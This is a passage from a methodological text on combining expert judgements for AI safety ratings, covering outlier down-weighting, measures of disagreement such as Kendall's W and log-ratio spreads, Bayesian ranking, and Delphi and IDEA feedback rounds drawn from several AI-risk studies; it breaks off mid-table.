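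Weighting by closeness is harder to evade, and some versions go much further than a ratio of five to one. Mohammadi and colleagues use a robust version of the geometric mean that sharply reduces an expert's share as their distance from the others grows. In their five-expert example, the third expert gives the last criterion 0.218, while the other four give it between 0.04 and 0.05. The method cuts the third expert's share to almost zero. They argue that it still takes everyone into account because it considers all the answers before setting the shares, but the third expert's answers then have almost no effect on the result.

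The rule treats a well-informed dissenter the same way as a lobbyist. Kułakowski and colleagues assume that honest, professional experts will mostly agree, so that outliers are probably "either dishonest or unprofessional". This is a poor assumption for AI risk, where one member may have seen unpublished test results or may be the only specialist in the misuse of biology, though it may be reasonable when experts are estimating something measurable. In the three-expert example, the rule with a ratio of five to one would cut the third expert's share from 33% to 11% and the weight of indicator 3 from 0.27 to 0.19. If the third expert is right about indicator 3, the rule has removed most of the evidence for it.

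Kułakowski and colleagues simulated 4,000 panels of 20 experts and "bribed" members, usually one to three, until the second-placed option won. The bribed experts rated that option 9 against everything else and the former leader 1/9. When the panel's average inconsistency was low, the corrections restored the original winner in 85% to 89% of cases. They also changed the ranking in 5% to 8% of panels where everyone was honest. But the simulations cannot measure the harm of ignoring a dissenter who should be heard, because the honest members of each panel all started from the same true weights and differed only by random error. The bribed answers were also cruder than those a competent lobbyist would give.

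A newer approach has a similar problem. *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* (Kułakowski, Pustelnik and Szybowski, 2026) treats all the experts' comparisons as one set of noisy measurements and calculates the weights by regression, possibly with a separate error variance for each expert. The regression also shows how uncertain each weight is. But if analysts estimate an expert's variance from the distance between that person's answers and the group's weights, and give noisier experts less influence, they will treat a consistent dissenter as noisy.

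Closeness also gives no protection once lobbyists are the majority, because the honest experts are then the outliers. An organiser who can add a couple of friendly experts can probably add enough to form that majority. It is safer to fix and publish the list of members before anyone answers, ask members to declare their interests, and keep the shares equal. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest using their method to identify the experts whose weights differ most, so that the panel can discuss why. The analysts can also recompute the weights leaving out one expert at a time. If the leading system changes when one person is left out, readers should know that the rating depends on that person, even if nobody suspects a motive.

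## Measuring and reporting disagreement between experts

Suppose ten experts weight jailbreak resistance, data protection and incident reporting. Five give them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other five give them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The rescaled geometric mean is about 0.36, 0.27 and 0.36. This gives jailbreak resistance and incident reporting equal weight, although every expert thinks one is seven times as important as the other. A panel whose members all considered the two equally important could produce the same averages.

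The consistency ratio (CR) doesn't reveal disagreement between experts. If each expert's comparisons are perfectly consistent, the combined matrix of their geometric means is too, so its CR is zero even when the experts disagree.

Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and asked how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The mean was 3.13, close to neutral. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, but safety researchers averaged 1.57. Safety researchers had little effect on the overall mean because they made up only about 9% of the sample (their averages are consistent with a group of seven people). Weighting the three groups equally would have given a mean of 2.80, on the other side of neutral, so the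 overall mean reflects the mix of respondents as much as their views.

### Distances, rankings and ratios

The simplest measure of disagreement adds up the differences between one expert's weights (w) and the group's (g), ignoring their signs:

distance = |w₁ − g₁| + |w₂ − g₂| + … + |wₙ − gₙ|

In the example, each expert's distance from the group is 0.34 + 0.07 + 0.26 = 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 2. This measure is good for identifying a lone dissenter, but here all ten experts are equally far from the group, so it doesn't show that they form two camps. It also gives the same distance for a fall in weight from 0.45 to 0.41 as for one from 0.05 to 0.01, although the second cuts the indicator's weight by four-fifths.

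Kendall's W measures how well the experts' rankings agree. *Applying Integrated Delphi–AHP to Maintenance Competency Prioritization in Industry 4.0* (2026), which weights the skills of factory maintenance staff, uses it alongside the combined comparisons of 15 experts. The analyst adds up the ranks that m experts give to each of n items. If Rᵢ is the total for item i and R̄ is the average total, then:

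W = 12 × [(R₁ − R̄)² + … + (Rₙ − R̄)²] / [m²(n³ − n)]

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if the totals are equal. In the example, jailbreak resistance gets five first places and five third places, for a total of 5 + 15 = 20. Incident reporting also gets 20, as does data protection with ten second places, so W is 0. If nine experts had been in the first camp and one in the second, the totals would have been 12, 20 and 28, and W would have been 0.64.

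A W of 0 shows that the panel has no common ranking, but not whether it is split into camps. Six experts who each chose a different one of the six possible orders would also get 0, without forming any camps. W also ignores how far apart the weights are. An expert with weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 and one with 0.34, 0.335 and 0.325 agree perfectly by this measure, but their weights could produce very different composite scores.

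Many analysts report the standard deviation of each weight instead, but this can hide disagreement. In the example, half of the experts consider data protection less than a third as important as jailbreak resistance, and the other half consider it twice as important. Yet the standard deviation of the data protection weight is exactly 0, compared with about 0.32 for jailbreak resistance and incident reporting.

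Mohammadi and colleagues object to this use of the standard deviation because it ignores the ratios between weights, which is also why they reject the arithmetic mean. They think tests that subtract one weight from another, such as the paired t-test, have the same fault. They instead take the logarithm of the ratio between two indicators' weights for each expert, then calculate the standard deviation of those logarithms across experts. This gives one standard deviation for each pair of indicators.

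For jailbreak resistance against incident reporting, five of the ten logarithms are 1.95 and five are −1.95, so their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 2.05. Raising e to the power 2.05 gives a ratio of 7.8, close to the factor of 7 by which each expert differs from the group. The ratio is above 7 because the formula divides by nine rather than ten. For jailbreak resistance against data protection, the standard deviation is 1.03, which gives a factor of 2.8, so this measure detects the disagreement that the ordinary one missed.

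The criticism is right about comparisons between indicators, but ordinary standard deviations are still useful for measuring disagreement about how much an indicator contributes to a composite score. All ten experts would count 20% of the data protection score, so a standard deviation of 0 is correct. Ratios can also exaggerate disputes over small weights. If two experts give an indicator weights of 0.01 and 0.05, the weights differ by a factor of five, but this can change a system's composite score by at most four points out of 100.

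Mohammadi and colleagues also offer a robust version, which is a poor choice for measuring disagreement. In their five-expert example, four experts rate the third criterion above the first by an average factor of 1.42, and the other rates the first 3.39 times as important as the third. The ordinary standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.704, but the robust one is only 0.048, which looks like near-unanimity because the method gives the dissenter almost no weight.

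When experts give ratings instead of weights, some researchers set a threshold for consensus. Saeri and colleagues declared consensus if 90% of experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and found it most often at the extremes of the scale. A split panel can meet this threshold if its median is near the middle. If half the panel answers 2 and half answers 4, the median is 3 and everyone is within one point of it.

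### Looking for camps

Cluster analysis is a direct way to find camps. In the usual method, K-means, the analyst chooses the number of groups and the computer places that many centres at random. The computer then assigns each expert to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. With two groups, the ten experts in the example would separate into their camps, and every measure of spread within each camp would be zero.

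The grouping depends on how the analyst measures distance between sets of weights. Mohammadi and colleagues grouped 148 airline passengers by the weights they gave to five aspects of baggage handling, once with ordinary distances and once with distances between logarithms of ratios. The two methods put about 50 passengers in different groups. With ratios, one group gave reliability a weight of 0.53, another gave responsiveness 0.47, and the third spread its weights more evenly. They criticise the ordinary method because the weights at its group centres did not add up to 1. That fault comes from the particular distance used in the test, since plain averages of weights that add up to 1 also add up to 1.

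K-means always returns as many groups as the analyst requests, even if opinions vary continuously. With 15 experts, one person can create a "camp". It is therefore worth checking whether the groups match anything else known about their members, such as profession, or the reasons they gave.

Field describes two views among AI experts, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent. The evidence is that certain answers are correlated. For example, experts who believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tend to think that operators can simply turn them off. But these correlations would also appear if experts were spread evenly between the two views, with many in the middle. To establish that there are two camps, one would have to group the experts by their answers rather than group the statements.

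### Thirty-eight academics and four chatbots

*Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI* (2025), from the University of Novi Sad in Serbia, is one of the few studies to apply pairwise comparison to the broad risks of AI. The author sent 52 questionnaires to people on a personal email list, mostly academic colleagues from 15 countries in Europe and the United States. They worked in fields ranging from engineering to economics and had "some familiarity with AI", so they were educated users more than AI specialists. Each respondent made 15 judgements, comparing six challenges in pairs.

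Forty-four questionnaires were complete. The author excluded six because their answers were too contradictory, with a consistency ratio (CR) "far above" the limit of 0.10, and analysed the other 38. Of these, 24 had a CR below 0.10 and 14 were above it, two of them at about 0.26. The study doesn't give the cut-off for exclusion, but it must have been higher than that. The average CR was 0.093, which the study calls satisfactory, but more than a third of the respondents analysed failed the usual test. Applying the limit strictly would have left fewer than half of the 52 people contacted.

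Some of the disagreement may have come from the instructions. In one example, respondents were to enter 5 for a challenge that is "strongly more important", but the next example used the same words for a 7. Two people with the same opinion could therefore have given different answers.

The author also put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and DedaAI, a platform then in development. Each respondent's weights came from the eigenvector method, and the author combined them with the geometric mean. The full set of group weights below is from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary whose figures match the totals in the study:

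| Challenge | 38 academics | Four chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and security | 0.259 | 0.445 |
| Ethical and moral considerations | 0.226 | 0.110 |
| Regulation and governance | 0.171 | 0.050 |
| Economic disruption | 0.166 | 0.225 |
| Social and cultural resistance | 0.093 | 0.069 |
| Resource and infrastructure limits | 0.085 | 0.101 |

Both groups ranked privacy first. The academics ranked resource limits last and the chatbots ranked regulation last, although the study's abstract says both ranked social and cultural resistance last. The academics considered privacy about 1.5 times as important as regulation, while the chatbots considered it nearly nine times as important. The author concludes from this that governance frameworks must allow for AI systems having different priorities. Four sets of answers from 2024 can't support that conclusion. The chatbots may have learned from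 much the same text, current models may answer differently, and ChatGPT had helped draw up the list of challenges.

One academic deliberately rated every challenge equal and so got a perfect CR of 0. The respondent explained that any challenge society leaves unmanaged could grow into a critical threat, so none deserves priority. The group average does not show that anyone rejected the idea of ranking the challenges.

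### Does a small deviation show competence?

The study reports that the academics' weights deviated from the group's by 0.04 on average, which it calls excellent and takes as confirmation of "the competency and quality" of the group. By the study's formula, the sum of absolute differences described above, the respondent who gave every challenge one-sixth is 0.31 from the group. For the average over 38 people to be 0.04, the other 37 would have to differ from the group's weights by only about half a percentage point per challenge on average, which is implausible for people who filled in 15 comparisons independently. The figure is more likely to be the sum divided by six, which is the average deviation per challenge.

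On that reading, the respondent who declined to rank anything has a deviation of 0.052, only slightly worse than the average academic. Someone who assigned the group's weights in reverse order, with resource limits first and privacy last, would deviate by only 0.104. A deviation of 0.04 is also about half the smallest group weight, 0.085. It therefore shows moderate agreement at best.

Dividing by the number of items also makes agreement look closer on longer lists. The largest possible sum of the deviations is 2, so the average deviation across the 37 indicators of the AI Safety Index could never exceed 0.054. An index developer who treated 0.04 or less as excellent would therefore rate agreement as excellent in nearly every case.

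Even close agreement would not show that the group was competent. The four chatbots had a smaller average deviation, 0.037, and the study concludes that they are competent too. Yet their group weights differ from the academics' by 0.087 per challenge, about twice the deviation within either group. If close agreement proved competence, both sets of weights would have to be good, even though one gives regulation 0.17 and the other 0.05. *Validating an AHP-Based Decision-Support Framework for AI Adoption in Public Administration* (Pevcin, Debelak and Hržica, 2026) rightly says that expert knowledge "is not self-validating" and that a model isn't valid just because it produces weights.

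### What the experts disagree about

No measure of spread reveals its cause. Experts may be answering different questions, believing different facts, expecting different futures or wanting different things, and each calls for a different response:

| Source of disagreement | Example in an AI rating | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | One expert counts a harmless refusal test as a jailbreak, another doesn't | Define the term and ask again |
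| Facts | One expert has seen test results that the others haven't | Share the evidence |
| Forecasts and causes | Experts disagree on whether incident reports prevent later failures | Run studies, record predictions and check them later |
| Values | Experts agree on the effects but care more about privacy or about security | Negotiate, or report the results separately |

Disagreements over definitions are the easiest to fix and the easiest to mistake for disagreements about substance. Saeri and colleagues included the welfare of AI systems in their list of risks, but their severity scale covered only harms to people and institutions. They told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. When they asked who was responsible for addressing this risk, some experts considered harm to AI systems and others considered harm to humans. The researchers sensibly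 left the item out of their main charts, because an average of answers to two different questions is meaningless. The experts may also disagree about the underlying issue. In Field's survey, 57% agreed that some present or future AIs may have welfare that people should care about, and 21% disagreed.

Disagreements over facts can be harder to recognise. Field found that the experts who worried least about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the concepts of AI safety. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field suggests better communication should start with these concepts. That may help, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

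*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on the sources of disagreement. It uses several language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. The models broke each argument into premises and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, looked for premises that contradicted each other, and identified the "root" conflicts, which would remain if the others were resolved.

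In the debate on existential risk, causal claims made up 40% of the root conflicts, forecasts 26%, facts 19% and values 11%. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree on whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. In the debate on jobs, forecasts made up 48% of the root conflicts, causal claims 38% and values 7%.

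Values and definitions mattered more in the debate on AI and human relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika, argues that conversational AI can measurably reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the measurements but doubts that comfort from an artificial partner counts as the same good, so another survey of lonely users would not settle their disagreement. Nearly three-quarters of the optimistic and pessimistic arguments did not contradict each other, often because the speakers were making claims about different things. However, the sample was small, and the larger role of values and definitions was not statistically significant.

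These percentages should not be applied to a panel that sets weights. Podcast guests argue about what will happen, while a weight partly reflects what an expert thinks matters, so values probably cause a larger share of the disagreement over weights. Speakers also often leave their values unstated, so the language models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises from the rest of the argument. Human reviewers found the extraction of the premises accurate, but an inferred value is easier to get wrong than a stated one.

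Organisers can still borrow the test for root conflicts by taking the comparison on which two experts differ most and asking each what would have to be true for the other's answer to be right. An expert who replies "if incident reports did prevent later failures" has raised a causal question that research could answer. One who replies that nothing would change their mind is probably expressing a value, in which case more evidence or another round of averaging won't resolve the disagreement.

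### Four ways to report the result

The choice of what to publish can matter more than the choice of average. The table below applies the split panel's weights to systems A and B from the start, whose scores are 90, 50 and 40, and 60, 70 and 80:

| Weights | System A | System B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| First camp (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 77 | 64 | A, by 13 |
| Second camp (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 47 | 76 | B, by 29 |
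| Geometric mean of all ten | 61 | 70 | B, by 9 |

A single average is enough if the experts mostly agree, or if every camp's weights put the same system first. Here it would show B as safer by nine points, although half the panel's weights put A well ahead. A regulator who has to issue one official rating may still need the average, but should publish the split beside it.

Reporting separate results for each camp is the most informative choice when the camps are real and the disagreement is about values. A hospital that cares most about incident reporting can then use the second camp's rating, and a bank worried about jailbreaks can use the first's. However, companies can advertise whichever rating makes them look better, and with a small panel the division into camps may be an accident of who joined. Separate results also work poorly for disagreements over definitions, because they preserve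 a misunderstanding that one more question could have cleared up.

Ranges are compact and work well for experts scattered around one central view. In the split panel, no expert gives jailbreak resistance a weight near 0.4, but most readers will take its range of 0.1 to 0.7 to mean "about 0.4". A full range also depends on the most extreme expert. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the panel, can leave out a minority completely. If eight experts say 0.7 and two say 0.1, its width is usually zero.

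Ranges for the systems can mislead too. A scores from 47 to 77 and B from 64 to 76, depending on which expert's weights are used. Each expert's weights clearly favour one system, but not always the same one, and the overlapping ranges make the systems look hard to separate. It is better to calculate the difference between the systems for each expert and report how many experts' weights favour each one.

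### The probability that one indicator outweighs another

A Bayesian model starts with a broad distribution of possible weights and narrows it using the experts' answers. Mohammadi and Rezaei (2019), in *Bayesian best-worst method*, apply this to answers from the best-worst method. The model has three parts:

1. It treats an expert's comparisons with the least important indicator as counts. An answer of 8 works like eight observations of that indicator, so indicators with higher counts get higher weights. The comparisons with the most important indicator work the same way in reverse.
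2. It assumes that each expert's weights are scattered around a set of group weights. A further number, γ, describes how tightly they are scattered.
3. A computer draws thousands of sets of group weights that are plausible given all the answers.

The probability that indicator i outweighs indicator j is the share of those draws in which it does:

P(i > j) = (number of draws in which wᵢ > wⱼ) / (total number of draws)

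Mohammadi and Rezaei tested the model on 50 students who had weighted six criteria for choosing a mobile phone. The average group weights were close to those from the ordinary method. Technical features had a weight of 0.205 and basic requirements 0.193, and the model gave a probability of 0.71 that technical features outweigh basic requirements. An ordinary ranking would have put technical features ahead without showing that the order is uncertain.

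If the model is right, 0.71 is the probability that the centre of the group's opinion lies on the side of technical features. It is not the share of students who preferred technical features, or the probability that those features are more important in some objective sense. As more people with the same mix of opinions join the panel, the model's estimate of the centre becomes more precise, so the probability can approach 1 even if a large minority still disagrees.

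A high probability doesn't imply a large difference either. Mohammadi and colleagues later developed a similar test that works with weights from any method, including AHP. Among the airline passengers, it gave 0.90 confidence that "assurance" matters more than "tangibles", although the two criteria had weights of 0.153 and 0.138.

For the panel with two equal camps, the probability that jailbreak resistance outweighs incident reporting is 0.5 by symmetry. It would also be 0.5 for a panel whose members all considered the two equally important. The estimate of γ would differ between the panels, but a ranking with probabilities doesn't include γ. The model also assumes a single centre of opinion, which the split panel doesn't have. Analysts should therefore look for camps before they fit the model, and fit it separately to each camp they find.

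For a panel of 15, a count of how many members gave each indicator the higher weight is easy to understand and needs no assumptions about how opinions are distributed. The organisers can also publish every expert's weights without names, so that readers can look for camps themselves. If the panel is so small that readers could guess who gave which answers, the organisers can let the experts choose between publishing individual weights and publishing only each camp's results.

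## Letting experts revise their answers after feedback

When a panel disagrees, the organisers can show the experts where they differ and ask whether anyone wants to change an answer. In the split panel, an expert who gave jailbreak resistance a weight of 0.1 may have misread the question, or may know something that the five who gave it 0.7 don't. A second round can reveal the mistake or the missing information. But some experts will move closer to the group's answer only because disagreeing is uncomfortable, and the final weights won't show why they changed their answers.

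### What to show the experts

| Feedback | What it may correct | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The spread of the group's answers | A slip, such as entering a comparison the wrong way round | Experts move towards the middle without a reason |
| Other experts' written reasons | A missing fact or a different reading of the question | A fluent writer persuades people of something false |
| The expert's own contradictions | Two answers that cannot both be right | Experts change whichever answer makes the warning disappear |

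Saeri and colleagues used the first two kinds of feedback in their survey of 24 AI risks. The experts saw histograms of the panel's ratings, along with anonymous comments giving reasons that the histograms could not show. After reading the comments, one expert changed their rating of the education sector's vulnerability to multi-agent risks (failures that arise when AI systems interact) from "minimal" to "high". The expert explained that students, teachers and administrators all use AI tools now, and that schools and universities vary so widely in IT maturity and resources that consistent oversight is difficult.

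Written reasons can also reveal that experts are interpreting the same question differently. Another expert kept rating governance bodies as "minimally responsible" for AI-enabled fraud, arguing that holding them responsible was like holding judges responsible for crimes, because a governance body's job is to make other people deal with the risk. Most of the panel rated these bodies as highly responsible for most risks. A clearer definition of "responsible" might settle this dispute, but more rounds of voting would not.

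Saeri and colleagues put an AI-generated summary above the experts' comments because long comments take time to read. For the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, the summary covered 12 comments, which experts could open and read in full. The summary became part of the debate when one expert quoted a sentence from it and argued against it. Organisers who use such summaries should check that they represent minority arguments fairly, because many busy experts will read only the summary.

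It makes sense to have experts address contradictions in their own answers before they see anyone else's. An expert who sees the contradictions and the group's answers together can remove a contradiction by copying the group, and the organisers then don't learn what that expert thought.

### A procedure for pairwise comparisons

Repeating a whole questionnaire of pairwise comparisons is a lot of work for experts. Weighting Saeri and colleagues' seven domains and the 24 risks within them takes 60 comparisons, so three full rounds would take 180 judgements from each expert. In the 2017 method by Tsyganok and colleagues, one expert at a time is instead asked to reconsider one answer.

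The method relies on the fact that any three comparisons that link four indicators are enough to calculate their weights. A complete matrix of four indicators contains 16 such sets, and one of n indicators contains nⁿ⁻². If an expert's answers are consistent, every set gives the same weights. If they aren't, the weights differ from set to set. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. The software calculates weights from every linking set in every expert's matrix. Three experts with four indicators produce up to 48 sets of weights.
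2. For each indicator, the software calculates how closely these weights agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. It averages two measures of scatter, one for how evenly the weights are divided among different values and one for the gaps between those values, and subtracts the result from 1.
3. If every indicator scores above 0.7, the analysts average the weights and finish.
4. Otherwise, they take an indicator that scored too low and compare each expert's answers about it with the ratios implied by the group's average weights. They pick the answer that is furthest away.
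5. They ask that expert to move the answer towards the group's ratio.
6. They recalculate the group's weights and start again from step 2.

The scatter in step 2 comes both from experts who contradict themselves and from experts who contradict one another. One number conveniently covers both problems, but analysts can't tell from a low score which one they have.

The limit of 0.7 comes from experience, and Tsyganok and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs a mathematical derivation. Their worked example doesn't show the feedback being used, because its three experts already agree closely enough on all four items that nobody has to reconsider an answer.

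Step 4 has a flaw that is easy to fix. It measures the distance between ratios by subtraction, which treats answers above and below 1 differently. Suppose five experts say how many times as important jailbreak resistance is as data protection, and the group's ratio is the ordinary geometric mean of their answers, 1.55:

| Expert | Answer | Difference from 1.55 | Factor between answer and 1.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
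| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1.45 | 1.9 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1.30 | 6.2 |

The fifth expert is the outlier because only they consider data protection more important. But the largest difference belongs to the first two, so the analysts would ask one of them to change. If the ratios had been stated with data protection first, the same answers would have been 1/3, 1/2 and 4, and the analysts would have asked the fifth expert. If they compared factors or, equivalently, the logarithms of the ratios, they would ask the fifth expert in both cases.

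A single expert's revision can noticeably change the weights. If the fifth expert moves from 1/4 to 1, the group's ratio rises from 1.55 to 2.05. If these were the only two indicators, the weight of jailbreak resistance would rise from 0.61 to 0.67.

### When an expert refuses

Tsyganok and colleagues don't say what happens if the expert declines to change the answer. The procedure continues until every indicator scores above 0.7, so an expert who keeps refusing could prolong it indefinitely or be asked again and again until they give in. Tsyganok and colleagues justify pressing for agreement by assuming that true ratios between the items exist. That assumption is reasonable when experts are judging which of two attacks is harder to carry out, but much less so when they disagree because one cares more about privacy and another about security.

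Saaty and Tran's procedure for one expert's contradictions handles this better, because the analyst accepts an expert's refusal to revise an answer and moves on to the next one. With a panel, the analyst can likewise ask about each outlying answer once, record the expert's reason for keeping it, and stop after the last one, even if agreement is still below the limit. The analyst can then report the final level of agreement as a finding about the panel, because no one pushed the experts to reach a target.

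Suggesting a specific number also puts pressure on the expert, as it does when software suggests how to remove a contradiction. A more neutral approach is to show the strongest reasons on each side and leave the box for the new answer empty.

Moving an answer towards the group's view can also make an expert's answers inconsistent with each other. Suppose an expert rates A twice as important as B, B three times as important as C, and A six times as important as C. These answers are consistent. The group thinks A and C are about equal, and the expert agrees to lower the 6 to a 2. The expert's consistency ratio (CR) then rises from 0 to 0.13, above the usual limit of 0.10. An expert who has really changed their mind about A and C should probably change one of the other two answers as well, so the analyst should show them all three together.

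### A Ukrainian panel that left out the feedback

Tsyganok, Holota and colleagues describe a similar approach in an account of an AI threat assessment, presented in Kyiv in 2023. If an expert's answers are too inconsistent, the organisers suggest that the expert revise them. They warn that averaging inconsistent answers can produce a number as uninformative as the average temperature of the patients in a hospital. They also want experts to be free to skip a comparison if they have a conflict of interest or don't know enough.

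In the assessment, however, they used neither pairwise comparisons nor feedback on the scores, because both would have taken too much of the experts' time. Nine experts from a research institute, the Ministry of Defence, a military academy and a security company worked remotely through a program called Consensus-2. Together they listed 46 threats. AI tools helped to group the threats that meant the same thing, and the experts voted on the best wording in each group without seeing who had written it. They could also reject a whole group. The experts then scored the eight remaining threats on a seven-point scale.

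Giving AI the right to decide to take human life came first with 47 points, and disinformation came second with 45. One expert could have reversed that order by lowering a single score by three points. The researchers assumed the scores were consistent without checking, so nobody asked whether any of the nine experts had misunderstood an item or would have changed a score after hearing a colleague's reasons. They say they did this because time was limited, and they recommend pairwise comparisons for future work. Asking only about the closest results, such as these top two, would have taken very little time.

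### Delphi studies and the IDEA protocol

In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the panel's answers, and may then revise their own. The organisers repeat this for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Anonymity is supposed to make experts judge an argument on its merits rather than by the reputation of the person who made it. It also lets them change their minds without embarrassment.

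A Delphi study can use pairwise comparisons, but many AI panels use Delphi for other purposes. The panel for the health chatbot index, for example, used it to select the indicators.

The IDEA protocol is a shorter variant in which the experts talk to each other. The name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use it in four steps:

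1. Each expert studies the question and gives a first estimate alone.
2. The experts discuss their estimates and reasons as a group.
3. Each expert gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. The analysts combine the second estimates.

Experts give four numbers for each quantity: their best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence. Murray, Barrett and colleagues also give the experts short calibration exercises and bring in superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, to question the experts' reasoning.

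This format would also suit pairwise comparisons. Suppose one expert says that jailbreak resistance is twice as important as data protection and another says four times. If their plausible ranges are 1 to 4 and 2 to 6, they hardly disagree, and the panel has little reason to discuss the difference. If the ranges are 1.5 to 2.5 and 3.5 to 5, they do not overlap, and the difference is worth discussing.

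Discussion clears up misunderstandings faster than written comments do, because people can ask what a colleague meant. But everyone knows who is speaking, so reputation and confidence can influence the result again. Answering alone after the meeting restores some independence, but an expert who has just lost an argument in front of colleagues is still less independent than one who read an anonymous comment.

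Murray, Barrett and colleagues don't require the experts to agree at the end. They fit probability distributions to each expert's numbers, pick an expert at random with equal probability, draw all the values from that expert's distributions, and repeat this many times. If the experts split into two groups, the combined distribution can have two peaks, whereas an average would fall between them. Analysts could do the same with weights by drawing one expert's full set at a time.

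### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues' study, published in June 2026, is one of the largest Delphi studies of AI risk. It had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all of them. The experts gave direct ratings and probabilities rather than pairwise comparisons. They judged how severe each risk would be, how vulnerable different groups are to it, and how responsible those groups are for dealing with it.

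For the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, consensus required at least 90% of experts to be within one point of the median. The methods section also requires more than 60% to choose the median itself, which rules out an evenly split panel. The supplement gives this second threshold as more than 50%, and the chart captions mention only the 90% condition. If 55% of experts answer 3, 20% answer 2, 20% answer 4 and the rest answer 1 or 5, the panel has reached consensus according to the supplement but not according to the methods section.

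The experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". How much of this contrast is real depends on which consensus rule the researchers applied. The 50% condition makes consensus easier to reach at the ends of the scale. When the median is 5, the top of the scale, more than half of the experts must have answered 5, so the condition is met automatically, but when the median is 3, very few may have answered 3. The 90% condition makes consensus easier to reach in the middle, because experts can answer 2, 3 or 4 when the median is 3, but only 4 or 5 when it is 5. If the researchers applied only the 90% condition, the real contrast is larger than the percentages suggest.

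Neither figure shows what the feedback achieved, because the experts may have agreed just as much in September as in November. Saeri and colleagues don't say in the paper or the supplement how far the ratings moved between rounds, but they have published their data, so others may be able to work it out.

The supplement includes comments from experts who changed their ratings and from others who refused. One had rated every group as at least highly vulnerable to false information and wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating." Another saw that colleagues had given low ratings for overreliance on AI, decided that the panel was underestimating the problem, and raised several of their own ratings, so feedback can push people further apart. The researchers chose these comments for their clarity and variety, so we can't tell from them how common each reaction was.

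From the second round on, the questionnaire came with each expert's earlier answers already filled in. This saves experts a lot of work, and may be one reason so many people finished. But an unchanged answer can then mean that the expert either read the comments and disagreed with them or scrolled past them. Organisers could tell these apart by asking experts to click "keep" or "change" for each item or, in a long questionnaire, only for the items with the most disagreement.

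### Nine experts and fifty estimates

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the IDEA protocol to a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. They estimated ten quantities, including the number of attackers, the chance that each step of the attack succeeds, and the damage. They estimated each quantity for five levels of AI capability, defined by the hardest test problem the AI could solve.

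That makes 50 estimates, each with four numbers and a written reason. Over two rounds, an expert would provide 400 numbers. Between the rounds, superforecasters led an online workshop on the points of disagreement. Murray, Barrett and colleagues estimate that a single scenario takes up to a month of part-time work. To keep the work manageable, the researchers left out any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI, because AI could not raise that chance much further. The organisers of a pairwise panel could similarly reduce the work by dropping comparisons on which the experts already agreed from the second round.

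Murray, Quarks and colleagues then checked whether experts were less sure of themselves when their estimates were far from the group's. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the plausible range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so being in a minority evidently troubled some experts much less than others. The researchers suggest that a low correlation may be a sign of over- or underconfidence, but they note that the measure assumes everyone has the same information. An expert who has investigated real ransomware cases may have good reason to be confident in an unusual estimate.

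The experts disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities, and their disagreement about those quantities grew as the AI became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Weights also lie between 0 and 1, so a narrow spread of weights is not good evidence that experts understand the subject well.

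Two sets of answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value one third of the figure for a world without AI, although the question was how much AI would add. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of capability. Either expert may have had a reason, but an automatic check could flag such answers to the experts before the group meets, so that the discussion can focus on real disagreements.

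### Does agreement mean improvement?

Organisers often present a narrower spread in the last round as a sign that the process worked. Simple algebra shows why it may mean nothing. Suppose every expert moves the same fraction λ of the way from their own answer x towards the group's average m:

new answer = x + λ(m − x)

If every expert moves a fraction λ of the way toward the group average, the average stays the same because the moves up and down cancel out, but the standard deviation shrinks to (1 − λ) times its old value. For example, if 15 experts' weights have a standard deviation of 0.10 and everyone moves halfway, the standard error of the average falls from 0.026 to 0.013. The result looks twice as precise, but the average is no closer to the truth, and the experts have learned only what the others think. A standard error calculated from the last round is therefore misleading, because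 it assumes that the experts answered independently.

Feedback improves the average only if the experts who are further from the truth revise their answers more than those who are closer. Suppose five experts predict what share of AI companies will report a serious incident next year, and the answer turns out to be 50%. Four say 20%, and the fifth, who has seen internal reports, says 50%.

| | Four experts | Fifth expert | Average | Error (percentage points) |
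|---|---|---|---|---|
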